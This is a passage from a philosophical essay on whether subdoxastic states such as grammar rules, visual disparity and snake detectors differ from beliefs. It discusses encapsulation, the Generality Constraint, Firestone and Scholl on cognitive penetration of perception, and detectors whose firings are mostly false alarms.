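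His shortest argument for this arrangement uses the Müller-Lyer illusion. The illusion persists even when the viewer has measured the lines, knows they are equal, and very much wants it to stop. Her visual system must therefore lack access to at least that belief and that desire.

The illusion also illustrates inaccessibility, the barrier in the other direction. The viewer can report that one line looks longer, but she can't report the intermediate states that produced this appearance, so she can't use them as premises. Encapsulation and inaccessibility don't entail each other, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as two sides of the same coin. We can imagine a viewer who could inspect every intermediate state of her visual system and reason from it, yet could not change how the lines looked. Few inferences would lead to her visual states, but many would lead from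 them.

Fodor's explanation of why modules evolved supports only one of the barriers. Perception has to detect what is here now, such as a predator, and can tolerate false alarms. A system that consulted everything the animal believed and hoped would be slow and biased. As Fodor puts it, "Prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals." This is a good reason to keep beliefs and desires out of perception, but it doesn't explain why the intermediate results of perception should be kept from belief.

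David Caplan, in a commentary printed with Fodor's précis, suggests that perception may look encapsulated even if no barrier isolates it. Very little of what a person knows bears on the grammatical structure of a sentence, so most of it would make no difference even if the parser could consult it all. On this view, the inferences are missing because the subject matter gives no reason to draw them.

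Stich's conditionals suggest a way to tell the two explanations apart, since a conditional can make anything relevant. Suppose an experimenter convinces a viewer that whenever a bell rings, a certain dot is displaced by five seconds of arc. The bell is now excellent evidence about the disparity, so if only irrelevance isolated the disparity state, hearing the bell should be able to produce it. If there is a barrier, the bell will lead the viewer to believe that the dot is displaced but won't produce the disparity state in her visual system. Stich expects the second outcome, but he presents it as very likely rather than as an experimental finding.

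### Beliefs that are cut off

Psychoanalysts describe beliefs that a person has repressed and cannot bring to mind, which would be a problem for the view that isolation distinguishes subdoxastic states from beliefs. Stich has some doubts about psychoanalysis, but he allows for these cases by counting a belief as accessible if the person would have access to it without interference from a mechanism such as repression. He thinks that if we discovered something blocking a speaker's access to her grammar, we might be willing to say that she believed the rules after all. We would be much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by their nature closed to awareness.

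A repressed belief may fail only one of Stich's tests. Suppose a man has repressed the belief that his brother cheated him. He denies it when asked, yet he reads his brother's letters with suspicion and finds reasons to avoid lending him money. He cannot report the belief, but it still combines with his other beliefs. If the repression also stopped these effects, the belief would be as isolated as a stored rule while the repression lasted. Whether it kept its content would depend on the question that arose over Mrs T, which is whether content depends on what a state could do in combination with other beliefs or on what it can do at present.

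Ordinary forgetfulness causes more trouble because it doesn't depend on a disputed theory. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan discusses information that people can use for some purposes but not others. (He is not the Egan who wrote on mental content.) One example comes from a friend who was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer.

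The friend believed that the power was off and that a computer won't work without power, but didn't conclude that the computer wouldn't work. The Chomsky case has the same form, since the premises are also in one person's head and the person doesn't draw the conclusion. A single failure of this sort therefore can't show that a state is not a belief. The cases differ in how easily the failure could have been avoided. Asking "Does your computer need electricity?" would have been enough to get the friend to draw the conclusion, but no comparable question would get an untrained speaker to reason from *r*.

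David Lewis reported a more lasting failure. He once believed that the railway tracks in Princeton ran roughly north to south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs imply that the third is false. Egan proposes that we stop explaining everything a person does by one body of beliefs. Different fragments, each perhaps consistent in itself, can guide different parts of behaviour. For example, one fragment might have guided Lewis on the train and another on the street.

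Lucille, another of Egan's characters, can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether the name is Gretl, she answers "Yes, of course." We would naturally say that she already knew it. But Hess's subjects could also have given the right answer to a suitable question, and Stich says that they would have been forming a new belief. One way to test whether the two cases really differ would be to take the photographs away before asking about the pupils. A man who could still confidently say which pair was larger would look much more like Lucille, while one who had to see the photographs again would fit Stich's description.

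Egan's choice of examples suggests a reason not to count a stored grammar as a fragment of belief, even if a fragment can be very small and guide only one kind of behaviour. He wants to explain behaviour that makes sense in the light of a person's beliefs and desires, and he points out that going upstairs to check email is deliberate and goal-directed, unlike a reflex or an automatic routine. The walker's flinch is a reflex, so by this standard it is a reason to posit a detector but not to credit her with a fragment containing the belief that there is a snake ahead.

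Circumscribed delusions fail the integration test in a different way. In the Capgras delusion, a patient insists that someone close to him, often his wife, has been replaced by a double. He may never look for the missing person or call the police, and evidence that the woman is his wife does not persuade him. He can report the delusion, so he has access to it, but it has little effect on the rest of his thought and action. Many philosophers and psychiatrists still call it a belief, while others argue that its isolation shows it is something else. The patient can usually answer questions about the supposed double and say how she differs from his wife, whereas a speaker cannot elaborate on a rule of her grammar in this way.

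Repression, poor recall and delusion can isolate a belief from general reasoning, so isolation alone does not distinguish other states from beliefs. The source of the isolation still might distinguish them. These conditions interfere with a state that could otherwise enter into general reasoning. As far as anyone knows, a speaker has no similar obstacle that could be removed to let her reason from her parser's rules. To connect the rules with her beliefs, she would have to acquire a new ability or study linguistics, and study would give her beliefs about the rules while the parser's own states stayed isolated.

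### Whether speakers know what words mean

Stich's grammatical example also faces a challenge from philosophers who think speakers know more about their language than they can say. The dispute is mostly about meaning. Gareth Evans held that a speaker has only "tacit knowledge" of the principles that give sentences their meanings. He thought this knowledge was not an ordinary propositional attitude like belief, because speakers use it only to speak and understand the language. By contrast, someone who believes a mushroom is poisonous can use that belief to stay healthy, protect a child or murder a rival. Crispin Wright makes the same point by asking what desire could lead a speaker to use her supposed beliefs about meaning in this one way, and how else she would use them if her desires were different.

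Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, accepts Evans's test but thinks knowledge of meaning passes it. She distinguishes tacit knowledge, which is inferentially isolated, from implicit knowledge, which a person can't put into words but can still use as a reason. When Sally hears Jane say "The dinner is ready", the meanings of the words and the way Jane combined them are reasons for Sally to interpret Jane as she does. On a view Waights Hickman takes from recent epistemology, a fact can be someone's reason only if that person knows it. Sally must therefore know these facts about meaning as a person, since they would not be her reasons if only a subsystem stored them.

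She also argues from the rationality of speech. Some philosophers hold that acting on a reason one does not know to be true is practically irrational. On that view, if people speak for reasons, and those reasons include facts about meaning that they don't know, then ordinary conversation is systematically irrational, which would be a strange result.

An opponent can avoid this argument by denying that Sally relies on such reasons. Perhaps she simply hears what Jane is saying, without using what she knows about the words. Jennifer Hornsby has suggested that we fail to notice this because we do have knowledge of meaning. The argument is most convincing for single words. People use what they know about a word's meaning to solve crosswords, make puns and avoid giving offence, each out of a different desire. It is harder to find similar variety in how people use a principle for combining an adjective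 with a noun, which most speakers could not state.

Even if Waights Hickman is right, her argument may not undermine the case of Chomsky and the rule *r*, because it is about meaning and *r* belongs to grammar. She thinks parallel arguments may be available for syntax but doesn't develop them. Her argument does not extend to binocular disparity, since nobody has reasons for seeing one dot in front of another. So knowing that a state belongs to the "language system" is not enough to settle whether it is isolated, and a defender of step 2 has to examine each kind of state separately.

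### Whether beliefs change what we see

Vision is the standard example of an encapsulated system, but many psychologists deny that it is one. They have reported that wearing a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, that wanting an object makes it look closer, and that thinking about one's misdeeds makes a room look darker. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that claimed such effects, and argued that none provides compelling evidence that what people think or want changes what they see.

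Fodor had set three conditions for a genuine counterexample. The information must come from outside the module's own database. It must affect perception itself rather than a later judgement. And it must affect the system normally used, not a backup that takes over when the stimulus is poor. Results from speech show how hard these conditions are to apply. When a cough replaces the first sound of "*eel", listeners hear "wheel" in "The *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "The *eel is on the orange". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that context reaches speech perception, since a list of English words would not favour one word over the other. But Fodor thought such effects of sentence context depended partly on how listeners choose to respond.

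One experiment that Firestone and Scholl relied on tests for this kind of confusion. Earlier researchers had asked volunteers to hold a wide rod across their bodies and judge the width of an opening by telling an experimenter how far to extend a measuring tape. Those with the rod chose a narrower width, and the researchers concluded that the opening looked narrower because it would be harder to pass through. In *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, Firestone (2019) describes repeating the study and getting the same result. He then replaced the tape with a second opening that the experimenter could adjust. As the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Look at Perception (Thank you, El Greco)* explains, the volunteers turned from one doorway to another, and both were wide enough that they might pass through.

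If the rod really made openings look narrower, it should have done so for both openings. The two distortions would then have cancelled out, and the volunteers should have matched the widths correctly. Instead they again chose a narrower width. A change in how the openings looked could not have produced this effect, so it must have had another source.

Firestone names this strategy after an old theory about El Greco, who painted oddly elongated figures. The theory was that an eye defect made the world look stretched to him. But the defect would have made his canvas look stretched too, so he would have painted figures of normal proportions. This reasoning assumes that the distortion affects both things being compared by about the same amount, which seems fair for two similar doorways.

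The volunteers might have guessed what the experimenter was looking for, because they were given a rod without explanation and then asked a single question about width. In a further experiment, Firestone told a new group, falsely, that the rod was there to help them keep their balance, and the effect disappeared.

Firestone's other well-known test used a pair of faces that many philosophers regarded as strong evidence against encapsulation. The images have the same average luminance, but the Black face looks darker than the White one. Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji attributed the difference to racial categorisation. Firestone noticed that the lighting and shading of the faces also differed, so he blurred them until most observers said the two people were the same race. Even observers who saw no difference in race judged the blurred Black face to be darker.

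This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the two doorways. It shows that differences in the images are enough on their own to make one face look darker, but not that race has no effect when the faces are sharp. Still, anyone who wants to use the original faces as evidence against encapsulation now has to separate the effect of race from the effect of those differences.

Firestone and Scholl's thesis is also narrower than the title of their paper suggests. They exclude effects that work by changing the input to vision, such as closing one's eyes, and treat many effects of attention similarly. They set aside effects of one sense on another, as when two beeps make a single flash look like two. They also set aside the nerve pathways that run from "higher" brain areas back to "lower" ones, because most areas have several functions and it is rarely clear which mental process a pathway influences.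 Critics complain that these exclusions leave too small a part of perception to be interesting. But some of the exclusions are reasonable for Fodor's purposes. A viewer who looks more closely at a line changes what her visual system receives without giving it a belief to use as a premise.

Years of experience can also change the visual system without involving a belief in this way. Adults in Western societies are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults in many other societies, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are almost immune to it. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich infer from these old findings that the visual environment of childhood shapes the visual system. They say the findings don't show that a viewer's present beliefs affect how the lines look.

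Philosophers have increasingly asked how much encapsulation matters. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2016), in *Firestone & Scholl conflate two distinct issues*, argue that perception could be distinct from thought even if higher-level cognition could influence it. E. J. Green (2020) accepts that beliefs can affect perception, but only within strict limits. Sam Clarke (2021) suggests that mental imagery can alter a perceptual module's input without adding to its database. Ned Block (2023) distinguishes perception from thought by the format of their representations, although he thinks there is a good deal of truth in modularity.

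Others think these compromises concede too much. In *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, Stokes and Bergeron argue that defenders of modules face a dilemma. If modules must be encapsulated, evidence that beliefs affect perception counts against their existence. If they need not be, the theory loses much of its explanatory power. Andy Clark goes further, holding that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, with higher levels supplying predictions to lower ones, and that there may therefore be no line between perception and thought. Drayson replies that even if each level influences the one below it, the top level need not influence the bottom one.

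Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, defends encapsulation without relying on experiments. Müller argues that without a visual module we could not explain how mere sensation becomes the perception of an object, and that since we do perceive objects, there must be such a module. The argument is only as strong as its claim that nothing else could explain this, and Clark's theory at least proposes a possible alternative.

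Step 2 could still hold even if Firestone and Scholl are wrong. Suppose a heavy backpack really does make a hill look steeper. Then the wearer's expectations about the climb can affect her visual system, but it doesn't follow that almost any belief could do so when combined with a suitable conditional. Most of these experiments also measure how things look to people, which is available to thought. The disparity state occurs earlier in visual processing, and an effect on the final appearance of a scene need not reach it. Evidence that something outside the visual system influences it also doesn't show that reasoning can use the information inside it. Even if desires altered Julesz's disparities, his viewers would still be unable to use a disparity as a premise.

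## Whether isolated states can combine as concepts do

The states inside a module might combine with one another even if the module were completely cut off from the rest of the mind. For example, a parser presumably uses the same representation of "the dog" when it processes "The dog barked" and "The dog slept". Thinkers also reuse concepts as components of different thoughts. If this reuse is what makes something a concept, a module's representations might qualify even if they have little or no contact with beliefs.

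The best-known condition of this kind is Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, from 1982. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. If the walker can think that the snake is asleep and that the dog is hungry, she can also think that the snake is hungry and that the dog is asleep. She need not believe either. Evans explained this by the structure of thoughts. Thinking that the snake is asleep involves two abilities, one for thinking of the snake and one for thinking of something as asleep, and she can use each without the other.

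Evans did not expect every representation to combine as concepts do. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, quotes Evans's example of how the brain locates a sound. We may say that the brain represents the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but it doesn't follow that this system could represent the speed of light or the distance between any other two things.

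Evans used the example of a poisonous mushroom to illustrate his remark that a belief is "at the service of many distinct projects". Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, explains how Evans connected this remark with the constraint. A belief can serve many projects only if the believer is sensitive to what supports it and what follows from it. What follows from "this mushroom is poisonous" depends on what follows from other thoughts about the mushroom and other thoughts about poison. The believer therefore needs one ability to think about the mushroom and another to think about poison. If this is right, inferential integration depends on having components that recombine.

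### Tacit knowledge and belief

Martin Davies used the constraint to explain how tacit knowledge, such as a speaker's knowledge of her grammar, differs from belief. Stich had argued that beliefs, unlike tacit knowledge, are accessible to consciousness and inferentially integrated. Davies argued that neither difference is fundamental.

He gave three reasons for doubting that consciousness distinguishes beliefs from other states. First, some beliefs are unconscious. Second, some of what guides conscious reasoning is also unconscious. A person can reason from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* to *q*, and offer the premises as her reasons, without being able to state the general rule. Third, a state could affect consciousness without being a belief. If someone felt a twinge whenever a certain state occurred in her language system, the twinge would be conscious, but nobody would take it for a belief about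 grammar. Skidelsky objects that this last case compares beliefs with experiences, which we already knew to be different.

Davies thought we could improve the criterion by asking whether being in a state enables the subject to have thoughts with the same content. But she can have those thoughts only if she has the concepts they require, so the improved criterion relies on concept possession. He accepted that integration separates beliefs from tacit knowledge, but he thought that integration also needed explaining and that concepts explained it. For example, a speaker cannot reason from the fact that "dog" is a noun if she has no concept of a noun.

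This explanation works less well for a linguist, who has the concept NOUN but can reason from her parser's states no more easily than anyone else. Davies can reply that she doesn't need the concept in order to be in those states, so their content is still nonconceptual. But then the explanation is that her states are isolated because they don't use her concepts, which comes close to restating that they are isolated.

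Davies allowed that the states of a processing system might happen to satisfy the Generality Constraint among themselves, whereas beliefs have to satisfy it. But beliefs and subdoxastic states together do not satisfy it. For example, an English speaker might think that a Finnish word on a tin is long, while her language system represents "dog" as a noun. She can't think that the Finnish word is a noun, because she lacks the concept of a noun. Her language system has no state with that content either, because it stores nothing about Finnish.

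Skidelsky argues that concept possession doesn't distinguish subdoxastic states in a principled way either. Many philosophers, Davies included, hold that perceptual experiences have nonconceptual content. If nonconceptual content is enough to make a state subdoxastic, then seeing a chair is subdoxastic, and nobody believes that it is. An experience is conscious and belongs to the whole person, and it seems to differ from the processing that underlies it. People with damage to the primary visual cortex can sometimes detect things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing.

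A defender of Davies could say that he only wanted to distinguish beliefs and similar attitudes from information processing, and that experiences are a separate matter. Skidelsky answers that the criterion would still fail to pick out subdoxastic states. She prefers to classify states by whether they belong to the person or to a part of the person.

Her objection works against using the criterion to sort states, but it doesn't show that subdoxastic states have conceptual content. It does challenge the expectation that isolation and nonconceptual content coincide. The look of a chair is available for reasoning in a way that retinal disparity is not, yet its content is nonconceptual on Davies's own view.

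### Two ways to read aloud

Davies used a simple reading task to explain when a system tacitly knows a rule. The task has 125 three-letter strings and fifteen pronunciation rules, five for each position in the string. Each rule gives the sound of one letter in one position. Suppose the first letter can be b, d, m, p or t, the middle letter a, e, i, o or u, and the last letter g, n, d, k or t. The rule for an initial b then applies to 25 strings, including "bag", "bet" and "bug", because there are five choices for each of the other two letters.

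Two readers pronounce all 125 strings correctly. One of them, List, has memorised each string's pronunciation separately. The other, Syst, has a mechanism for each rule, so the same mechanism operates whenever a string begins with b. According to Davies, Syst tacitly knows the rules because each group of 25 pronunciations has a common cause. List's pronunciations have no such common causes, so List doesn't know the rules, even though it always conforms to them.

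We could tell Syst and List apart by damaging or teaching them. If Syst lost its mechanism for an initial b, it would have trouble with 25 strings, while damage to one of List's entries would affect only one. Together, the five strings "bag", "den", "mid", "pok" and "tut" contain every letter in every position where it can occur. A reader like Syst could in principle learn all fifteen rules from them and then pronounce the other 120 strings, whereas List would have to learn those one at a time.

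The example also bears on isolation, though this extension of it is not Davies's. Suppose Syst is a module in a woman's mind and sends its results only to her speech muscles. An experimenter flashes "bug" on a screen, too briefly for her to notice any letters but long enough for Syst to respond, and her lips begin to move. She believes that if the first letter was a b, she has won a prize. She doesn't conclude that she has won, because Syst's representation of the b cannot combine with that belief. Although it is isolated from her beliefs, the representation can still combine inside the module with those of any of the five middle letters and any of the five last letters.

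Integration is also possible without this kind of recombination. Introductory logic often uses a single letter for a whole statement, such as *P* for "There is a snake on the path." A mind that worked this way could infer *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*," whatever *Q* is. *P* would then be about as promiscuous as beliefs are on Stich's account, although no part of it stands for snakes and the mind could not use it to form a thought about a different snake. Recombination and integration are therefore separate conditions, even if human beliefs satisfy both.

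Mark Richard, whose work Skidelsky discusses, suggests why two sets of states might fail to interact even if each is well connected internally. A person who believes that there will be trouble if Twain is asleep, and also believes that Clemens is asleep, may not conclude that there will be trouble, because she represents the same man in two ways. A module's states and a person's beliefs might fail to combine for a similar reason, and we could not infer from that failure how well the module's states combine with one another.

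Whether Syst satisfies Evans's constraint depends on how we divide up its representations. If we treat "The first letter is b" as a subject and a predicate, the constraint requires that a system able to represent this, and to represent that the middle letter is a, should also be able to represent that the middle letter is b. Syst can't do that. It satisfies the constraint only if we count "initial b" as one component and ask whether it combines with every middle and last letter.

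Free recombination isn't sufficient for having concepts either. A combination lock with three dials can show any of a thousand numbers, but it doesn't represent anything. Still, someone who thinks isolated states lack conceptual content because they can't recombine has to find out whether those states have reusable parts, and can't infer the answer from the module's isolation. The snake detector's firing has no such parts, since it either occurs or doesn't. Davies imagined a similar creature that has a detector for a hawk diving on a beetle but can't represent a beetle diving on a hawk. These detectors fail the recombination requirement because their states have no parts, and connecting them to belief would not by itself change that.

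### Whether perception has a different kind of content

Heck (2007), in *Are there different kinds of content?*, uses the Generality Constraint to argue that perception and thought have different kinds of content. Duhau (2009), in *Conceptuality and Generality*, sets out the argument's two premises, that thoughts satisfy the constraint and that perceptual states do not. Both write about conscious perception, but the same reasoning would apply to states inside a module if those states failed the constraint.

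Heck's cases of such a failure are hypothetical. Perhaps vision represents relative distance only for things close together in the visual field. A person might then see that one post is nearer than a second, and that the second is nearer than a third, without her visual state representing the relative distance of the first and third. Or perhaps vision can represent sameness of colour only within a small connected surface. In a related example, Grzankowski looks at a chart of coloured squares. Two neighbouring squares look the same to him, but to compare one with a distant square he has to glance back and forth and rely on memory.

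Duhau doubts that these cases show a failure to meet the constraint. The example of the posts concerns drawing a conclusion from two perceptions, but the constraint concerns combining familiar components in new ways. A person who cannot compare two distant patches of colour at a particular moment may still have the general ability to see that two patches match.

The second premise rests on a claim about what explains our ability to recombine thoughts. Suppose that thoughts are sentences in an internal code, and that anyone who can form the sentences for "a is F" and "b is G" can swap their parts to form those for "a is G" and "b is F". Heck argues that swapping the symbols produces the right thoughts only if each symbol has its own content and keeps it in the new sentence. The explanation must therefore include structure in the content as well as in the code. If perceptual states don't satisfy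 the constraint, we have no reason to attribute that structure to their content.

Duhau concentrates on the first premise and asks how much recombination the constraint requires. On the weakest reading, each part of a representation must combine with at least one other representation the subject has. Perceptual states very likely meet this condition, since a person who sees one patch as a certain blue can presumably see another patch as the same blue. On the strongest reading, every part must combine with every other representation. Nothing meets that condition, since someone who can believe that Mary runs and want to see kites in the sky cannot believe "Sky Mary kites run".

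One compromise is to require only that every subject combine with every predicate. Duhau objects that we have no reason to expect perception to have subjects and predicates. If the test requires them, perception fails because of how we defined the test, and nothing interesting follows about its content.

Duhau then considers versions based on modules. A lenient one requires a state's parts to recombine within their own module, and perceptual states could easily satisfy it. A severe one requires them to combine with representations in every other module, which no state can do. An intermediate version requires them to combine with representations in some other modules or in central thought. She holds that perceptual states satisfy this one too, because they serve as inputs to thought and justify beliefs.

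The last step of Duhau's reply is the weakest. A photograph can justify the belief that a gate was open, but no piece of the photograph could replace a word in a sentence about the gate. Similarly, a perceptual state might lead to a belief and justify it without contributing any parts to it. If so, Heck could adopt the intermediate version, on which thought might meet the condition and perception fail it without either result being true by definition. Duhau leaves open whether the premise could be defended on some reading. The intermediate version gives a clearer result for states deep inside a module, because they don't supply parts to beliefs or even justify them directly.

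### A difference in content or in the state

Even if thought satisfies the constraint and perception fails it, the two might still have the same kind of content. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, illustrate this with two codes for the squares of a two-by-two grid. One code uses an ordered pair of numbers, so switching the order of ⟨1,2⟩ gives ⟨2,1⟩, which names a different square. The other uses a letter for the column and a number for the row, so (a,2) and (2,a) name the same square. Because order has no role in this second code, it hardly makes sense to ask whether the code allows the switch. Yet both codes name the same four squares, so a rearrangement that is possible in only one of them doesn't show that they have different kinds of content.

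Grzankowski attributes the difference to the mental states. On his account, a person who thinks that the snake is asleep thinks of the snake, thinks of being asleep, and takes the second to apply to the first. If she can also think that the dog is hungry, she has everything she needs to think that the snake is hungry. Perception need not involve thinking of anything in this sense, so it can fail the constraint and still have the same kind of content as thought.

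He gives a reason to prefer this arrangement, which is that we posit contents partly to say what different representations have in common. An English sentence and a French one can mean the same thing, and a person can believe that things are just as they look. If beliefs and perceptions had different kinds of content, it would be harder to explain how someone can believe exactly what she sees, or how seeing it justifies her belief.

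Grzankowski points out that an internal code would not explain generality without further assumptions. The meaning of each sentence could depend on the meanings of its parts even if the code's rules allowed "Mary loves Peter" and excluded "Peter loves Mary". Heck separately objects that a psychological law about particular sentences in one person's code might apply to nobody else, whereas contents are general enough to appear in such laws. Grzankowski replies that types of mental state, such as thinking of something, are general enough too.

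His proposal affects the final step of the argument about isolated states. A module does not think of nouns, so on his account we would expect its states to fail the constraint when we apply it to thinkers. But this failure would be a fact about the kind of state they are. To conclude that they lack the content of a thought about nouns, we would also have to assume that sharing such a content requires the same abilities.

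### Weaker versions of the constraint

Evans allowed that the constraint may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". Dickie's *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) argues against Evans's strong version and for a weaker one. Clapp and Duhau treat the constraint as a template, which we complete by specifying what counts as being able to have a thought, what counts as entertaining it, and which new combinations the subject must be able to entertain.

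Elisabeth Camp strengthens the demand on combinations by including odd ones such as "Caesar is prime", which Evans seems to have wanted to exclude because only numbers can be prime. She also proposes that a creature can think something only if it can do so independently of any particular stimulus. Syst fails this test because it responds only when letters are in front of it. A grammar module might do better if it also helps the speaker compose her own sentences.

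Evans believed that entertaining a thought requires knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. Even ordinary adults sometimes fail to meet this requirement. In an example that Clapp and Duhau adapt from John Searle, we know roughly what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true, but without some special context we have no idea what would make "The health care bill passed Obama" true. A module never meets the requirement, because it is not a thinker and has no such knowledge. The circuit for "and" is not a thinker either, so it cannot find an inference compelling, as Peacocke requires.

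Peter Carruthers rejects a strong version of the generality constraint, which requires that a creature with the concepts F and a could in principle combine each of them with every other concept it could possess. He requires only some combinations, partly because he thinks the strong version would deny concepts to most animals. Jacob Beck argues that analogue magnitude states, which represent quantities approximately, violate the constraint. Such states are hard to tell apart when the quantities are close, so an animal might represent 10 as less than 20 and 11 as less than 22 without being able to represent 10 as less than 11.

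The table applies some of these versions to Syst, on the assumption that it is a module, and to the snake detector.

| What the version requires | Syst | The snake detector |
|---|---|---|
| Each part combines with at least one other representation (Duhau's weakest reading) | Yes | No, since its firing has no parts |
| The parts recombine within their module | Yes | No |
| Some combinations, not all (Carruthers's preferred version) | Yes, if its components count as concepts | No |
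| The parts combine with representations in other modules or in central thought | No | No |
| Independence from any particular stimulus (Camp) | No | No |
| Knowing what it would be for the thought to be true (Evans) | No | No |

Carruthers illustrates the strong version with bees. A bee may be able to represent that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it, but be unable to represent that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. It navigates by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside, and it may have no way to combine the two sets of representations. If so, the strong version implies that the bee has no concepts.

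Clapp and Duhau disagree. If the bee has two representational systems with different grammars, the mixed representation isn't well formed in either, so being unable to form it doesn't count as failing a test of generality. A module and the belief system might also have different grammars. In that case, the walker's inability to combine her parser's representation of a noun with her belief about the dog would not be a failure of generality.

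This defence could make the constraint impossible to violate, because whenever two representations fail to combine, we could say that they belong to different systems. Clapp and Duhau recognise a related danger in the case of a creature whose thoughts have no internal structure, like the entries in a phrase book. If the only rearrangements that count are those the creature's own grammar allows, it passes trivially, because there are none. By that standard the snake detector would pass as well. To avoid this result, we need a reason for treating two systems as separate other than the fact that their representations don't combine. The bee's reliance on different senses inside and outside the hive is such a reason. For a parser, we would need evidence about its code, not just the fact that its states don't interact with belief.

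## Processing steps that do not preserve truth

According to step 3 of the argument, the few links that isolated states do have often fail to preserve truth, and so can't replace the inferences that give a concept its content. But a processing step can fail to preserve truth for several reasons, some of which matter much more to content than others.

### Four kinds of step

Some perceptual processing seems to be valid deduction. According to Emmert's law, an object's perceived size is proportional to its perceived distance multiplied by the angle it takes up at the eye. If two posts take up the same angle and one looks twice as far away, it should look twice as tall. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, describe how theorists also use such calculations to explain illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a drawing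 of a receding track, and the upper one looks longer. The drawing makes that bar seem farther away, so the visual system multiplies by too large a distance. The multiplication is correct, but the result is wrong because a premise was false. A module can therefore give false results even if all its steps preserve truth.

Probabilistic estimation yields conclusions that the evidence makes likely but doesn't guarantee. The visual system uses it to work out the layout of a room from flat images. Under step 3, this counts against modules having conceptual content, whereas Fodor holds that perception resembles thought because it goes beyond the stimulus.

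A biased rule of thumb produces one kind of error more often than another. Someone who treats every mushroom she can't identify as poisonous will often be wrong, but she may still be wise to do so.

Some steps transform things that are not claims. An image filter might replace each number in a grid with the difference between it and its neighbour. A parser might join "the" and "dog" into a phrase. "The dog" is neither true nor false, so the idea of preserving truth does not apply to the step that produces it.

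Whether we classify a step as truth-preserving depends on what we take the states to mean. Suppose the grid contains 40 and 52, and the filter writes 12. If these are only numbers, 12 is neither true nor false. If 40 and 52 represent the brightness of the light at two points, 12 represents the difference in brightness, and the step is valid arithmetic. Similarly, the parser's state might represent that the two words form a noun phrase, which is true or false.

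Step 3 can't show that the states have no content, because we can say that a processing step leads from truth to falsehood only after we have given the states contents that can be true or false. Such failures can at most count against a particular interpretation of their contents, by showing how often the processing would go wrong if the states had those contents.

We also have to decide what to count as a premise. The snake detector goes from "there is a long, thin, curved shape" to "there is a snake". If we add the premise that everything with that shape is a snake, the same step becomes a valid deduction from a false premise. *Varieties of Inference?* (Malmgren 2018) points out that philosophers have largely neglected how much information belongs in an argument's premises and how much in its rules. We can ask a person whether she accepts the general claim, while in a module we could look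 for a stored premise that has other uses or that damage could remove separately. The snake detector has no such premise, so it is more natural to treat the connection between the shape and the snake as a rule.

### Why truth matters to computation

Fodor's theory of thinking gives a reason to care whether a module's steps preserve truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes part of the theory as the claim that mental processes are causal processes defined over the syntax of mental representations. A mechanism can respond to a symbol's shape, but it is hard to see how it could respond directly to its meaning. Logic suggests a way around this problem. The circuit for "and" responds only to the shapes of strings, yet when # means "and", none of its steps leads from truths to a falsehood.

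*Does Semantics Run the Psyche* sums up Fodor's position as the view that beliefs and desires have their effects through a syntactic structure that reflects their semantic properties and relations. On this view, computation can explain thinking because the causal connections between symbols match the relations between their meanings. If an interpretation of the symbols rarely produced this match, we would have little reason to accept it. Suppose someone claims that a pocket calculator's "5" means seven and that its other symbols have their usual meanings. On this interpretation, the calculator gets 2 + 3 wrong, along with every other sum whose answer is 5. The interpretation is much more likely to be wrong than the calculator.

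William Ramsey uses a similar idea to say when a state between a system's input and output is a representation. As Ludwig and Munroe explain it, the state has a content if assigning it that content lets us describe the process as a series of transitions that make sense given what the states mean. They object that someone could consistently accept this description and still hold that there is only causal organisation between input and output. Even if they are right, we can use the test to reject bad interpretations.

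We should not reject an interpretation just because some steps fail to preserve truth, since a good estimate also respects relations of meaning. A more reasonable test is whether most of the steps would lead to falsehoods under that interpretation, and whether we can explain why a system that works well would make such errors.

### A detector that is usually wrong

Suppose 1 in every 100 things encountered on the path is a snake. Missing a snake does 1,000 units of harm, a needless flinch does 1, and no other outcome does any. Detector A fires at 99% of snakes and 20% of other things. Detector B fires at 80% of snakes and 1% of other things. The table shows the results for 10,000 encounters, 100 of them with snakes.

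| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Snakes detected | 99 | 80 |
| Snakes missed | 1 | 20 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 99 |
| Firings that are right | 99 of 2,079 (about 5%) | 80 of 179 (about 45%) |
| Total cost | 1,000 + 1,980 = 2,980 | 20,000 + 99 = 20,099 |
| Cost per encounter | 0.30 | 2.01 |

Detector A is much more useful than B, although about nineteen out of twenty of its firings are false alarms. Given how much worse a missed snake is than a needless flinch, flinching is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 1,000. That chance is only 1 in 7,921 when A does not fire, but it is still about 1 in 490 when B does not fire, so a walker relying on B would do better to flinch anyway.

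*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains many of the body's defences in this way. A response that gives complete protection is worth making whenever the probability of danger exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss from the danger. For example, if fleeing from a lion uses 100 calories and prevents a loss of 10,000, an animal should flee from any noise that has more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of such responses will be false alarms, and that this is normal. That figure applies only to noises right at the threshold, because an animal will be right more often when it flees from more suspicious noises. But the example shows why a healthy system might produce mostly false alarms.

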